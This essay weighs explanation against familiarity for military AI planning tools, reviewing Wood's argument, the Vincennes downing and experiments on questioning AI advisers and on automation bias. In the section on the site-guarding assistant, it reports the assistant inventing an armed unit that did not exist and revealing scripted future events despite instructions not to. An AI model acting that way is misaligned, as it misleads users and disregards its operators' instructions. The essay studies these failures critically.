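Wood wrote about weapons and other systems in combat, in response to the view that armed forces should not use AI they cannot explain. His argument has four premises.

Wood first argues that reliable prediction is enough for responsible use. Soldiers who know when a weapon will work properly and when it won't, and who act on that knowledge, can use it ethically and lawfully without knowing why it picks its targets. One objection Wood considers is that nobody can know in advance exactly what a drone mapping a network of tunnels will do, because nobody knows what it will meet there. Wood answers that the same is true of a soldier sent into the tunnels, and that it is enough for the drone's handler to be able to predict what it will do in a given situation.

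The second premise is that this ability comes from familiarity. A handler cannot read a combat dog's mind but knows from long training together when it will behave, when it may do something unexpected, and when it will reliably misbehave. An animal psychologist may understand dogs in general better but predict this one less well. Wood can tell apart six kinds of sniffing by his dog Buddy, one of which means that Buddy has found food and is trying to reach it first. He could describe this sniffing to a stranger as faster and more frantic, but the stranger would not know Buddy's other sniffing well enough to compare.

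Third, explanations do not make users familiar with a machine. An explanation short enough to read in combat leaves out many of the subtle factors behind a decision, while a full explanation takes too long to read and may require an engineer's training. Some explanations also mislead. Wood cites an image classifier whose heatmaps marked the parts of a picture that counted as evidence for each label, but the map for "Siberian husky" looked almost the same as the map for "transverse flute".

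The fourth premise is that commanders may treat a system's explanations as a "check box" that makes it acceptable to deploy. They may assume that anyone who has general training or has used a similar system can operate it, and they may stop investing in the close teaming that makes it safe.

Wood concludes that explanations mainly help designers and troubleshooters, and that the people who deploy a system need long practice with it. He assumes that developers act in good faith and test thoroughly, and that the system does not keep learning in the field.

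The third premise is weaker for planning than for combat. Wood grants that knowing why a weapon acts as it does might help soldiers learn more quickly when to use it. He argues against rich explanations partly because soldiers in combat have little time to read them, but a staff with 16 hours to plan a crossing has more time, and its work of finding faults in a plan resembles troubleshooting. Querying can also build familiarity, because an officer who changes the river level 50 times and watches the plan change gets practice with the tool, whether or not its written reasons are useful.

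The fourth premise is plausible, but Wood offers no data for it, and teaming could just as easily become a box-checking exercise. An army could certify every officer who has spent 40 hours with a tool without testing whether they can predict its mistakes. Dominguez, McDermott and Brown (2020), in *Human Machine Teaming Elements of AI-Enabled Course of Action Wargaming*, planned a better check for an Army program that recommends courses of action. An interviewer would ask users when the system does badly and when it excels. An examiner could then compare their answers with the system's record.

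### The *Vincennes*

Wood's example of failed teaming is the USS *Vincennes*, an American cruiser that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf on 3 July 1988, killing all 290 people on board. The ship had Aegis, an advanced air-defence system of radars and computers, but the crew mistook the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter. Wood quotes a diagnosis of "overconfidence in the abilities of the system" and a poor interface. He argues that the cause was a series of failures in teaming and in cooperation between units, and that explainable software would not have addressed the problem.

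Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official inquiry, published as the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew*, the inquiry found that the crew misinterpreted Aegis data on the aircraft's altitude, speed and bearing. The airliner was climbing in a civilian air corridor, but the crew concluded that it was descending at the speed of a fighter, possibly to attack. The captain ordered two missiles fired when it was nine miles away. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reports that the first public account, from the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, also described the aircraft as diving and outside the corridor. Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported leaked findings that blamed the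 crew rather than the equipment.

These findings support Wood's main point. The crew had the right data in front of them, so an explanation of how Aegis processed its radar returns would probably not have saved the airliner. "Overconfidence in the system" fits the findings less well, because a crew that trusted the computer's altitude reading would have concluded that the aircraft was climbing.

The remedies also complicate his use of the case. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reports that the defence secretary promised to change the displays that show critical information on approaching targets and to test Aegis operators psychologically for combat. A clearer display improves observability, which is part of good teaming but closer to explanation than to a handler's long acquaintance with a dog. Familiarity would have helped only if it had led the crew to read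 the screen correctly while they believed they were under attack, and one disaster is not enough to tell whether it would have.

### From weapons to plans

A soldier who can predict that a missile will home in on a particular radar knows most of what matters about firing it. But a planner who could predict exactly which plan a tool would produce would hardly need the tool. Planners need to predict whether the plan will be good, which is harder to learn from experience.

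Buddy's owner sees the dog sniff many times a day and finds out within seconds what he was after. A brigade staff might plan a river crossing twice a year. No two crossings share the same ground, enemy and weather, and most exercises end before anyone finds out whether the plan would have held the road junction for a week. Nobody tries the option the commander rejected. Even when the outcome is known, it is an imperfect measure of the plan because it also depends on luck and the strength of the opponent.

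Suppose one in five of the tool's plans for marshy ground is badly wrong, and one exercise in ten includes a marsh. Each exercise then has a 2 per cent chance of exposing the fault. An officer who takes part in ten exercises a year for two years will see 20 plans, and the chance that none of them shows the fault is 0.98²⁰, or about 67 per cent. An officer who never saw the fault might leave the post convinced that they knew the tool well.

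A long record without failures is weaker evidence of reliability than one might expect. The 3/*n* limit on the failure rate *p*, found by solving (1 − *p*)*ⁿ* = 0.05, applies here as it does to Hill and Blair's oracle. After 100 exercises without a failure, the true rate could still be about 3 per cent. The officer with 20 such exercises can rule out only rates above about 15 per cent.

A model update weakens even that evidence. If the vendor replaced the model after the first 70 exercises, only the last 30 tested the current version, and the limit rises to about 10 per cent. The old exercises are still useful evidence if the new version resembles the old one. If each counts half as much as a new one, the staff has the equivalent of 65 exercises and a limit of about 4.5 per cent. But nobody outside the vendor is likely to know whether half is the right figure.

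Some of a tool's habits are much easier to learn than others. In a single field exercise, the staff can compare dozens of predicted travel times with the actual ones. They could learn within days that the tool underestimates travel times on muddy tracks by 20 per cent, and correct for it. The same is true of fuel, loading times and bridge capacity, but not of enemy reactions or whether a deception will work. Long practice therefore suits the parts of a plan that the staff can check often and quickly against what happens. Confidence in the tool's travel times should not lead them to trust its judgement of the enemy.

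Software also has an advantage over dogs. A staff can run the same version on 100 old problems overnight, and what one headquarters learns about it applies to every identical copy.

### Blaming the wrong adviser

Even when people get feedback, they may draw the wrong lesson from it. Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, had volunteers command an aircraft carrier and five aircraft in a naval game. Once a minute, for up to seven minutes, players had 30 seconds to decide how many aircraft to send to defend their own carrier and how many to send against the enemy's. One AI adviser recommended numbers for defence and another for attack. Both were trained by reinforcement learning, and each had data only on its own region.

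Neither adviser gave ideal advice. The defence adviser tended to recommend launching several aircraft at once as soon as the enemy appeared, whereas players scored better when they launched late and gradually. The attack adviser favoured attacking early, but attack timing affected the score less. A player who had lost therefore had most to gain from overruling the defence adviser.

Parakh and Feigh analysed 26 people who each played six games after two practice games. After a bad game, players often kept the same approach to defence but launched their attack later in the next game, whereas after a good game they were much more likely to keep the same attack timing. Heavy losses also led players to defend more cautiously overall, which was the wrong change for many of them. Parakh and Feigh suggest that players blamed their losses on too little defence and so held attacking aircraft in reserve.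 They interpret the pattern as a bias in how people attribute errors when results come late and several advisers are involved.

The experiment has limits, most of which Parakh and Feigh acknowledge. They identified the best strategy from the scores in these games but did not prove it was best. They inferred blame from what players did and have not yet analysed the questionnaires that asked about each adviser's mistakes. A player might have delayed the attack because it was the easiest thing to change, without blaming the attack adviser. The players were gamers aged 18 to 39 with about an hour's experience, so the results don't show what a year of practice would do.

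The conditions were nevertheless easier than those in a headquarters. The delay was at most seven minutes, the screen showed a running score, and there were only two advisers. A staff may wait weeks for a result that depends on a dozen programs and several hundred people. If the staff learns the wrong habit from that result, practice will increase its confidence but not its accuracy.

Parakh and Feigh recommend interfaces that show how much each decision contributed to the result. To estimate this after an exercise, a staff could replay the plan in a simulator, changing one adviser's recommendation and keeping everything else the same. Ten advisers would require at least ten replays, and more if their errors interact. The staff would also need several hours to discuss the results, which would be no more accurate than the simulator.

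### Handlers, joint training and frozen versions

Wood would give each system, or small group of linked systems, a dedicated handler who trains with it from development through deployment. He does not estimate the cost. An army with 50 large headquarters that wanted two handlers in each, to cover day and night, and one more in training would need 150 experienced planners. It would also have to keep them in post for perhaps four years instead of two, which could hurt their careers unless the army changed how it promotes people. The rest of the staff might stop checking the tool because they expect the handler to do it, but the commander would have one person to ask whether a plan looks like the tool's usual work.

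Joint training mainly takes time. A planner who works through 100 problems at four hours each needs 400 hours, or ten working weeks. Staff can make those hours more useful by looking for failures instead of waiting for them. Nurkin and Siegel recommend experiments in which people test the limits of their machines and learn where they fail. For the marsh fault, 20 problems set in marshes would have a 99 per cent chance of producing at least one bad plan, compared with 33 per cent for 20 ordinary exercises. To include marsh problems, someone must either suspect that marshes cause failures or choose a set of problems varied enough to cover them.

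When officers rotate out, they would still take much of what they have learned about the tool with them. According to Klein and colleagues, skilled teams become predictable to each other through long experience together, while bureaucracies with high turnover rely on explicit procedures instead. A headquarters could keep a file of the tool's known faults. Such a file may convey little, just as Wood's stranger could not recognise Buddy's frantic sniffing from a description. But it can include the original problems on which the tool failed, so a new officer can run them and watch it fail. Someone has to maintain the file and retest every entry after each update to the tool.

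Freezing the version would protect what the staff has learned, but the staff would have to go without better models. Suppose 4 per cent of the old model's plans have a serious flaw and an experienced staff catches half of them, so 2 per cent get through. A new model has flaws in 3 per cent of its plans, but the staff doesn't know its habits yet and catches only a quarter of them. Then 2.25 per cent get through, and the better model is more dangerous for a while. If the new model's flaw rate were 2 per cent, only 1.5 per cent would get through, and the staff should switch at once. With models improving as fast as they did in 2026, a year-long freeze could easily let through more flawed plans than switching would.

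A shorter freeze, covering only the final exercises before an operation and the operation itself, would lose less. It conflicts with Hegseth's aim of fielding new commercial models within 30 days of release, and the contract would have to require the vendor to keep the old version running and fix its security faults. During the freeze, the handlers could run the new version on the stored problems and study every plan that differs from the old version's. If each comparison took half an hour, 100 problems would take 50 hours per update. With monthly updates, that would be more than a week of one handler's time each month.

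## Experiments on questioning an AI adviser

Querying, revising and long practice all depend on people asking the tool questions. Premise 4 is that planners do ask them in the time they have. Building a tool that can answer any sensible question about a river crossing doesn't show whether a busy officer will ask one. Few researchers have watched military users closely enough to find out, so much of the evidence comes from experiments in which people judged loans, predicted incomes or read factory data. Some of these experiments tested what people understood afterwards, while others only asked how well they felt they understood, or measured something else.

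### Guarding a site with an AI assistant

The simulation company CAE and Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) ran one of the few military experiments. In *Evaluating an LLM-based Course-of-Action-Analysis assistant for simulated tactical decision-making*, Price, Coutino and colleagues (2025) connected a language-model assistant to CAE's simulation software and asked people to protect a sensitive site beside a waterway. Players commanded a drone, a patrol boat, a security guard, an armed response unit and an emergency vehicle. Intruders, attacks, false alarms and environmental hazards appeared at set times. For each threat, the player had to send a unit to identify it, then make sure the right units dealt with it. A lost civilian, for example, needed only the guard.

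Three agents, all running OpenAI models, made up the assistant:

1. A planning agent (o1) read the mission, the rules, the units' capabilities, a list of threats and US Army manuals, then wrote a course of action for the whole scenario. It did this once, at the start, in about two minutes. Players never saw this plan directly.
2. An advising agent (o1-mini) followed the simulation's event log and turned the plan into a suggested next step, such as sending the guard to the lost civilian. It took about ten seconds.
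3. A conversational agent (GPT-4o) answered typed questions, using the other two agents' output and the conversation so far. Players could ask for reasons, for a detailed plan, or what to do if no guard was available.

The agent that explained the plan had not written it, so the reasons it gave were an interpretation of another model's text. Even a sensible answer might not be faithful in the sense of premise 3.

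The players were ten CAE employees with an average age of 45 and no military experience. Each played under low and high demand, with and without the assistant, in an order that varied between players to even out the effects of practice. Under low demand, players faced five threats, one after another, over ten minutes, while under high demand they faced fourteen, which could overlap. An eye tracker recorded where the players looked.

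### About one question per session

The researchers encouraged players to use the assistant but let them ignore it. Players asked an average of 1.0 substantive questions in the low-demand session and 0.7 in the high-demand one. They also gave about four yes-or-no replies per session to the assistant's prompts, such as an offer of a detailed explanation.

At least six of the ten players asked no substantive question, since the mean of 1.0 and standard deviation of 1.9 would otherwise be impossible. The same follows from the high-demand figures, a mean of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 1.1.

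Lack of time cannot fully explain this, because players asked hardly more questions when they had five threats than when they had fourteen. Price and colleagues suggest that the task was too simple. Almost every threat called for sending a suitable unit and leaving it there, and players who can see what to do have little reason to ask why. A brigade's river crossing would give officers more to ask about.

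The number of questions matters because each one is a chance to find a flaw. If each question has a 5 per cent chance of exposing a serious flaw in a plan, ten independent questions have about a 40 per cent chance of exposing it (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

Although players seldom questioned the assistant, they spent about 20 per cent of their viewing time on it. Its advice came as full sentences in a plain text window, which took time to read. Under high demand, players looked at the simulation for 312 seconds with the assistant, compared with 386 without it. They also spent less time on the window that reported what their units had found, 65 seconds rather than 92.

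The assistant did not improve their results:

| Average result | Low demand, no assistant | Low demand, assistant | High demand, no assistant | High demand, assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threats investigated | 100% | 96% | 83.6% | 67.1% |
| Threats resolved | 80.0% | 76.0% | 42.1% | 41.4% |
| Seconds before investigation | 40.7 | 47.5 | 73.3 | 73.1 |
| Rated workload | 38.6 | 50.9 | 65.9 | 70.7 |

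Only one of these differences was statistically significant in paired comparisons of each player's results with and without the assistant: the drop in threats investigated under high demand, from about twelve of the fourteen to about nine. The paper also reports analyses of variance meant to separate the effect of the assistant from the effect of demand, but the paired comparisons are safer to use because several of the F values in those analyses do not match their p values. For instance, an F of 0.37 appears with a p value of 0.001, when the p value should be about 0.55.

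Price and colleagues attribute the drop to distraction, which fits the eye-tracking data. More favourably, players with the assistant may have concentrated on finishing jobs they had started, since they resolved about 62 threats for every 100 they investigated, compared with 50 without it. But the person responsible for a sensitive site would still want someone to look at the other five threats.

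### What the players thought, and what the assistant made up

Players rated how understandable and predictable they found the assistant, and the average fell from 68.8 under low demand to 54.4 under high demand. Their trust in it fell from 70.0 to 52.5. The first rating measures only how well players felt they understood the assistant. Nobody tested whether they could predict its next suggestion or name an assumption behind the hidden plan.

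The fall in rated understanding is also weak evidence. Its p value was 0.049, just under the usual threshold of 0.05, and it would not be significant after the correction for multiple comparisons that the researchers applied to their performance results. If the fall is real, pressure may have made the assistant harder to follow, or the assistant's advice may have been worse when threats overlapped, because it had no data on where the units were and could not consider distance when setting priorities.

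The research team read the logs and judged most of the advice credible, but did not measure its accuracy objectively. In one log, the assistant placed the site's main entrance on the north side, where the map showed water. It had only a general description of the site, and at other times it acknowledged that it lacked this information. In another log, a player asked whether more armed units were available, and the assistant said yes, although its instructions listed only one. This was a good question to ask about a plan, but the answer left the player worse informed than if they had not asked.

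Players also found that they could ask the planning agent what would happen next and sometimes get a correct answer, because it had read the scenario files. The researchers had instructed the model not to reveal future events, but whether it followed this instruction seemed to depend on which model they used. Officers in an exercise might likewise learn to extract the script from a tool, and they would look diligent if judged by how many questions they asked.

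The experiment's paired comparison of ten people had about an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of one standard deviation, so it could easily have missed smaller benefits or harms. The players worked for the company that made the simulation, and they had to learn the simulation, the rules and the assistant during a visit of at most 90 minutes. Trained officers would have had more attention to spare. The models were old by late 2026, and newer ones would probably invent fewer armed units, but better advice could give people less reason to question it.

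The design also could not isolate the effect of asking questions, because no group received the same advice without a way to query it. The players were reacting to events within seconds, while a staff may have 16 hours to plan a crossing. The results are therefore more relevant to using a chat window beside a live map than to using one during the military decision-making process (MDMP).

### Planning exercises at a Marine Corps college

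Officers with more time and a harder problem used a language model selectively. *Human-Machine Planning* (Chapa and Cantu, 2025) describes the 2024–25 academic year at the Marine Corps Command and Staff College, when a small number of students had access to a language-model tool in four of the college's five planning exercises. Chapa and Cantu, a faculty member and a graduate, drew on student surveys and the vendor's usage data. They don't report how many questions the students asked, and nobody measured how well the students understood their plans.

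Students used the tool most during mission analysis and less in later steps. This fits poorly with the case for interactive tools, because a staff needs to ask why a plan takes the southern route, and what it assumes about the track, after the plan has been drafted. Students who kept using the tool in later steps rated its answers more highly. Chapa and Cantu suggest that persistence brought better results, but students may also have persisted because they were already getting good answers.

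Students also used the AI adviser more outside their own specialties. An Army artillery officer was much keener to consult it when an exercise put him in another job, such as sustainment planning. In the final and largest exercise, many students worked in their own fields and often found its answers redundant.

This is a reasonable way for each officer to save time, but the people who ask are then the least able to recognise a wrong answer, such as the outdated load limit of the canal bridge. An experienced engineer might doubt the figure but see no need to ask.

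Students often turned to one another instead of the tool to settle questions, debate options and improve their products. This has advantages because a colleague may know the terrain and can take responsibility for an answer. But a colleague who has not examined a machine's plan cannot explain what it assumed. The students were also using the tool to help with their own planning, so a staff given a finished plan by a machine might have more reason to question the machine.

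Chapa and Cantu want teams to restructure their work around the tool. They recommend ready-made prompts, training, coaching by experienced users, and checkpoints at which teams must use AI output, for instance when they compare courses of action. Training would address a real problem, since most students had little experience with such tools and their enthusiasm soon turned to frustration. Ready-made prompts could help people who don't know what to ask, like those in the pilot that Fouilhé and colleagues ran. Compulsory checkpoints would produce more questions, but a tired staff could meet the requirement by repeating the same few each time.

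### Choosing questions and learning about a model

Asking more questions would be useful if it helped people understand the machine better. Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems* (XAI is short for explainable AI), using a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. One group of online volunteers chose questions from a menu, such as which attributes mattered most or what would happen if one of them changed, and read the answers in a chat window. A second group received all the explanations at once in a written report.

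Before and after this training, both groups predicted the model's output for a set of people, without any help. This tested how well they understood the model. An examiner could test an officer in a similar way, by asking how a plan will change. The two groups did about equally well before training, but afterwards those who had chosen their own questions predicted the model significantly better (p = 0.004). They did not feel that they understood it better, or report more confidence in their final predictions, than the other group.

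The people who improved most asked more questions than those who improved least. They typically began with the most important attributes and then explored changes to single attributes. Yet both groups rated single-attribute changes as the least useful kind of explanation. A designer who removed the features users rated least useful might therefore remove the one that taught them most. This comparison covered only 15 people in each group, and keener participants may have both asked more and learned more.

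The main result has a weakness too. The researchers recruited 200 people but analysed only 107. They excluded, among others, people who justified their final predictions with an attribute that had no effect on the model. Good explanations should prevent that mistake, so excluding people who made it could have distorted the comparison between the groups.

### When conversation persuades

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) reports a more worrying result from 306 people who judged loan applications. Each made ten decisions alone and could then revise them after seeing advice from an AI that was right 70 per cent of the time. One group got only the advice. Others could also explore explanations through a dashboard, one of two scripted chats, or by typing questions to a chat assistant built on GPT-4.

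To measure understanding, the researchers asked participants which three factors had most influenced their decision and compared the answers with the AI's own ranking. The GPT-4 group did significantly worse than the dashboard group and both scripted-chat groups. Participants' sense of how well they understood did not differ significantly between the dashboard and the scripted chats. The tests reported in the paper do not support the claim in its abstract that conversation improves understanding.

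The effect of the conversations is clearer when the AI was wrong. When people's first answer was right and the AI disagreed, those without explanations kept their answer 57 per cent of the time on average, compared with 29 per cent for those with the dashboard and 11 per cent for those with the GPT-4 chat. The GPT-4 group spent 62 minutes on the experiment, compared with 22 for people without explanations, but was only slightly more accurate, at 63 per cent compared with 62.

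He and colleagues suspect that plausible explanations contributed to the illusion of explanatory depth and also led people to overestimate the AI's ability. Their measure of understanding is questionable, because a person who knew exactly how the AI ranked the factors but disagreed with it would name different factors and score badly. The fall from 57 to 11 per cent does not depend on this measure, however. Another limitation is that the GPT-4 group was a follow-up that was not in the registered plan.

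The two experiments gave people different reasons to ask questions. Mindlin's volunteers had to learn how a model behaved, and the best performers in the final test earned a bonus. He's participants had to decide on loans, and a fluent explanation gave them a reason to accept the advice and move on. This may explain much of the difference between the results, although no experiment has compared the two aims. Staff officers working on an order are more like He's participants. To get the benefit Mindlin's volunteers had, they might need separate sessions in which their only task is to predict what the tool will do.

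### Explaining what an explanation leaves out

Even an accurate explanation can mislead people who infer more from it than it shows. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, interviewed nine people about explanations of a model that scored applications for a higher credit-card limit. One explanation was a curve showing how an applicant's score would change if a single factor changed. Participants used the curve's shape to judge how important that factor was, which the curve could not show. Several people kept this misreading when the researchers offered the correct information through a dashboard or an ordinary chat assistant.

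The researchers then built a chat assistant that checks whether the explanation on screen can answer the user's question. If it can't, the assistant explains why and shows one that can. A language model handles the conversation, conventional software calculates the explanations, and a prepared file describes the limits of each type of explanation.

In an experiment with 316 people, one group saw only an explanation. A second used a version of the chat that pointed out the explanation's limits, and a third used the full version, which also supplied the missing information. Everyone in the chat groups had to ask at least five questions about each of two applicants. The researchers then took the chat away and tested all three groups on new applicants. The right answer to six of the ten test questions was "cannot tell from this explanation".

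| Average test score | Explanation only | Chat that states limits | Full chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chart of each factor's importance | 49.3% | 61.5% | 76.0% |
| Curve for a single factor | 40.1% | 49.2% | 72.0% |

These scores measure understanding, and the differences are large. People's sense of how well they understood again did not match the scores, since their ratings of how easy the explanation was to understand did not differ significantly.

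Learning to answer "cannot tell" can't fully explain the gain from the chat, because people also did better on questions that the explanation did answer. With the importance chart, scores on those questions rose from 67.6 to 80.4 per cent. However, people in the chat groups spent about six minutes longer on the study, and some of the gain may have come from the extra time. The test also covered only what a chart can show, and not whether the model's score was any good.

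A planning tool could use the same method. Suppose a display shows low expected losses for the southern crossing, and an officer asks whether the plan would still work if the river rose. The tool would reply that the estimate assumes the present water level, then rerun the plan with a higher one. Without that reply, the officer might think the low losses mean the whole plan is robust.

Xuan and colleagues also provide indirect evidence on premise 4. Their participants had to ask at least ten questions in total and asked an average of about 12. Price's players had no minimum and asked about one per session. The tasks were too different for a precise comparison, but people didn't ask many more questions than they had to in either study. A headquarters that wants its planners to question a tool will probably have to make questioning part of the job and set aside time for it.

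### Conversation or a display

Planners can also examine a plan without typing questions into a chat window. In *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026) gave 134 managers, mostly from manufacturing, access to the same factory data through either a dashboard or a chat assistant built on GPT-4o. The managers completed three tasks, each of which required them to find and combine more information than the last.

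The easiest task was to find the day with the lowest consumption. Chat users finished it in 81 seconds on average, compared with 118 for dashboard users. In the hardest task, chat users took 380 seconds and dashboard users 339, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The chat group was also about eight percentage points more accurate in the easiest task, but about three points less accurate in the hardest. Across all three tasks, neither accuracy nor time differed significantly. Chat users reported a lower mental workload, but this advantage also shrank as the tasks became harder.

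The experiment measured performance and perceived effort, but not understanding. It also gave everyone the tasks in the same order, so practice with the dashboard may account for some of the change. Figliè and colleagues suggest another reason, which is that a dashboard keeps many figures in view, while a chat user has to remember earlier answers or scroll back to them. Comparing two courses of action by speed, losses and fuel similarly requires keeping track of several figures. An officer might reasonably ask a chat assistant for the load limit of one bridge, but use a map and a table to compare two crossings.

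The managers were no more willing to base a decision on the chat alone than on the dashboard alone. They were more willing to rely on the chat once they had verified its information with another analytical tool. A planning interface could make such verification easy by showing the source figures next to each answer.

### Do people and AI do better together?

Individual experiments vary so much that pooled results are useful. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. To compare results measured in different units, they used Hedges' *g*, which is approximately

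*g = (average with both − average of the comparison) / standard deviation*

People working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (*g* = −0.23). The losses came mainly in tasks where people chose between fixed options. In tasks where they created something, the average effect was positive but not reliably above zero. By this division, developing a course of action is a creative task, and choosing between two finished ones is a decision.

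The result also depended on whether the person or the AI was better at the task alone. In one experiment, people identified birds correctly 81 per cent of the time and the AI 73 per cent, and together they reached 90 per cent. When the same experimental set-up was used for spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time and the AI 73 per cent, but together they reached only 69 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. This counts against relying on officers to question a tool on subjects outside their specialties, where the Marine Corps students used theirs most.

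Most of those experiments predate the wide use of language models. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the work for generative AI, using AI agents to find papers and extract the data. A model from a different family checked 30 papers and found no incorrect means, standard deviations or sample sizes. By 26 October 2026 the analysis covered 1,955 results from 420 papers, and the pattern was much the same. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (*g* = −0.35). If scores followed a bell curve, the average score for people with AI would be higher than about 70 per cent of scores for people alone, but higher than only about 36 per cent of scores for the better performer alone. The second comparison uses only 171 results, because most experiments did not test the AI alone.

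Explanations made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis, but in the newer one people gained more from AI when it gave explanations. Vaccaro and colleagues treat the newer finding as exploratory because experiments with explanations may differ from the rest in other ways, and because the team tested many such factors without correcting for the number of tests.

Both analyses pool measures of performance, such as accuracy, quality and speed, and do not measure understanding. A person can score better by copying a good adviser without learning anything about its reasons. For an armed force, comparing people using AI with people alone is often more relevant, since the law requires people to judge the lawfulness of attacks however good the AI is. But it still matters that people using AI do worse, on average, than the better of the two would alone.

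Dividing the work may recover some of that loss. In the 2026 analysis, people and AI did better when they handled different parts of a task, whether compared with people alone or with the better of the two. This finding is also exploratory, and only three of the 106 experiments in the 2024 analysis had assigned separate parts in advance. In the river crossing, the tool could calculate the bridge timetable while the staff judged how the enemy would react, instead of the tool producing a complete plan for the staff to approve. The officers would have fewer of the machine's conclusions to question, and an engineer could check most of them with a stopwatch.

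## Trusting the machine too much or too little

After questioning a tool, officers still have to accept or reject its plan. Premise 5 is that what they learn from the questioning improves this decision. The aim is to accept advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong, which researchers call appropriate reliance.

| | Officer accepts | Officer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance, including algorithm aversion |
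| Advice is wrong | Over-reliance, including automation bias | Appropriate rejection |

Algorithm aversion means rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine, and automation bias means accepting a machine's advice without checking it properly. Each term describes both an error and its cause. An officer who carefully checks a machine's bad plan, misses the flaw and accepts the plan has relied on it too much, but not because of automation bias.

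The number of recommendations a staff accepts is a poor measure of whether it trusts a tool at the right times. Suppose a tool makes 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right, and a staff accepts 48 of the right ones and 4 of the wrong ones. The vendor then adds fluent explanations, and the staff accepts 60 right ones and 12 wrong ones. The total accepted has risen from 52 to 72, which the vendor could advertise as a gain in trust, but the staff now accepts only a quarter more good advice and three times as much bad advice.

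Even measuring accuracy would miss the problem, because correct decisions rise from 64 (48 acceptances and 16 rejections) to 68. The staff accepts 12 more good plans but also 8 more bad ones, so it is worse off if accepting a bad plan does more than one and a half times as much harm as rejecting a good one. In a river crossing, the staff may lose a battalion by accepting a bad plan, whereas rejecting a good one may add only a few hours of work.

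A better measure is the acceptance rate for right advice minus the acceptance rate for wrong advice, which works like the score for finding planted errors. In this example, it falls from 40 percentage points (60 − 20) to 15 (75 − 60).

### Friend or enemy

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested how people respond to advice in a military task. They surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. They first had five practice rounds with feedback and no time limit. In the ten test rounds that followed, they had 10 or 7 seconds and some features were hidden.

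After most answers, participants saw a recommendation from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could keep their answer or change it. The adviser had either "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested and trained. Horowitz and Kahn chose at random whether the recommendation was right.

The researchers expected people who knew nothing about AI to distrust it, people who knew a little to trust it too much, and people who knew a lot to be more discerning. To test this, they combined participants' knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it into one index. The predicted chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20 per cent at the bottom of the index, rose to 25 per cent, then fell to 16 per cent at the top.

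The curve fits their theory, but it doesn't show that the most knowledgeable people relied on AI appropriately. It includes every change of answer, whether the advice was right or wrong, so the drop among the most knowledgeable could reflect better judgement or just more stubbornness. That part of the curve is also based on few people, since three quarters of participants scored below about 0.31 on an index that ran to almost 0.9.

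If the pattern holds for planning tools, a staff may be most at risk soon after a short introductory course, when its officers know enough to feel confident. This is an extrapolation, because the index measured general background in AI, not experience with one tool.

### The West Point cadets

In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point took the same test. They came from a compulsory course in international relations, and 45 per cent of those invited completed the survey. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) compared the cadets with 702 participants from the earlier survey who were no older than 25 and had attended university.

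The cadets changed their answers 6.5 per cent of the time and the public 11.6 per cent. The paper's summary statistics give higher figures, 14 and 23 per cent, without explaining the difference, but in both sets of figures the cadets changed their answers roughly 60 per cent as often as the public. They changed 8.5 per cent of answers when the adviser had been extensively tested and 4.6 per cent when it had not. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made almost no difference to them.

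Kahn and her colleagues see this as a sign of justified confidence, since the cadets responded to evidence of reliability. But the researchers had set the accuracy of the advice at random, so the "extensively tested" adviser was no more likely to be right. The cadets couldn't have known this, and their response was sensible. But their response also suggests that the same phrase in a vendor's brochure would influence officers even if the testing was poor.

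To separate good reliance from bad, the researchers examined the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could check the answer against the picture:

| Outcome in easier rounds with AI advice | Cadets (516 rounds) | Public (1,592 rounds) |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice | 3.9% (20) | 9.0% (143) |
| Counted as rejecting right advice | 44.4% (229) | 45.1% (718) |

Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets were less prone to automation bias than the public but just as prone to algorithm aversion, and that aversion was much more common than automation bias in both groups.

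The figures for aversion are probably far too high. According to the paper, this analysis covers advice that contradicted the participant's first answer. Such contradictions should occur in about half the rounds, because there are two possible answers and the advice is right or wrong at random. Yet 516 is close to the total number of easier rounds in which cadets should have received AI advice (236 × 5 × 4/9, or about 524). The count of "rejections" therefore seems to include cadets who were already right, received advice that agreed with them, and had nothing to change.

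Counting only the changes avoids this problem. If half the advice was right, the cadets received right advice in about 258 rounds. Subtracting the 229 supposed rejections leaves about 30 changes from a wrong answer to a right one, compared with 20 from right to wrong. The same calculation for the public gives about 80 helpful changes and 143 harmful ones. These rough estimates suggest that the advice made the public less accurate and did the cadets little harm or good, which is a respectable result for the cadets because the advice was no better than chance.

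### Was it the training?

Kahn and her colleagues think West Point's training in AI and in high-stakes decisions may explain the cadets' advantage, but acknowledge they can't prove it. The experiment had no group of cadets without the training. The public took the test in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and the cadets took it three years later.

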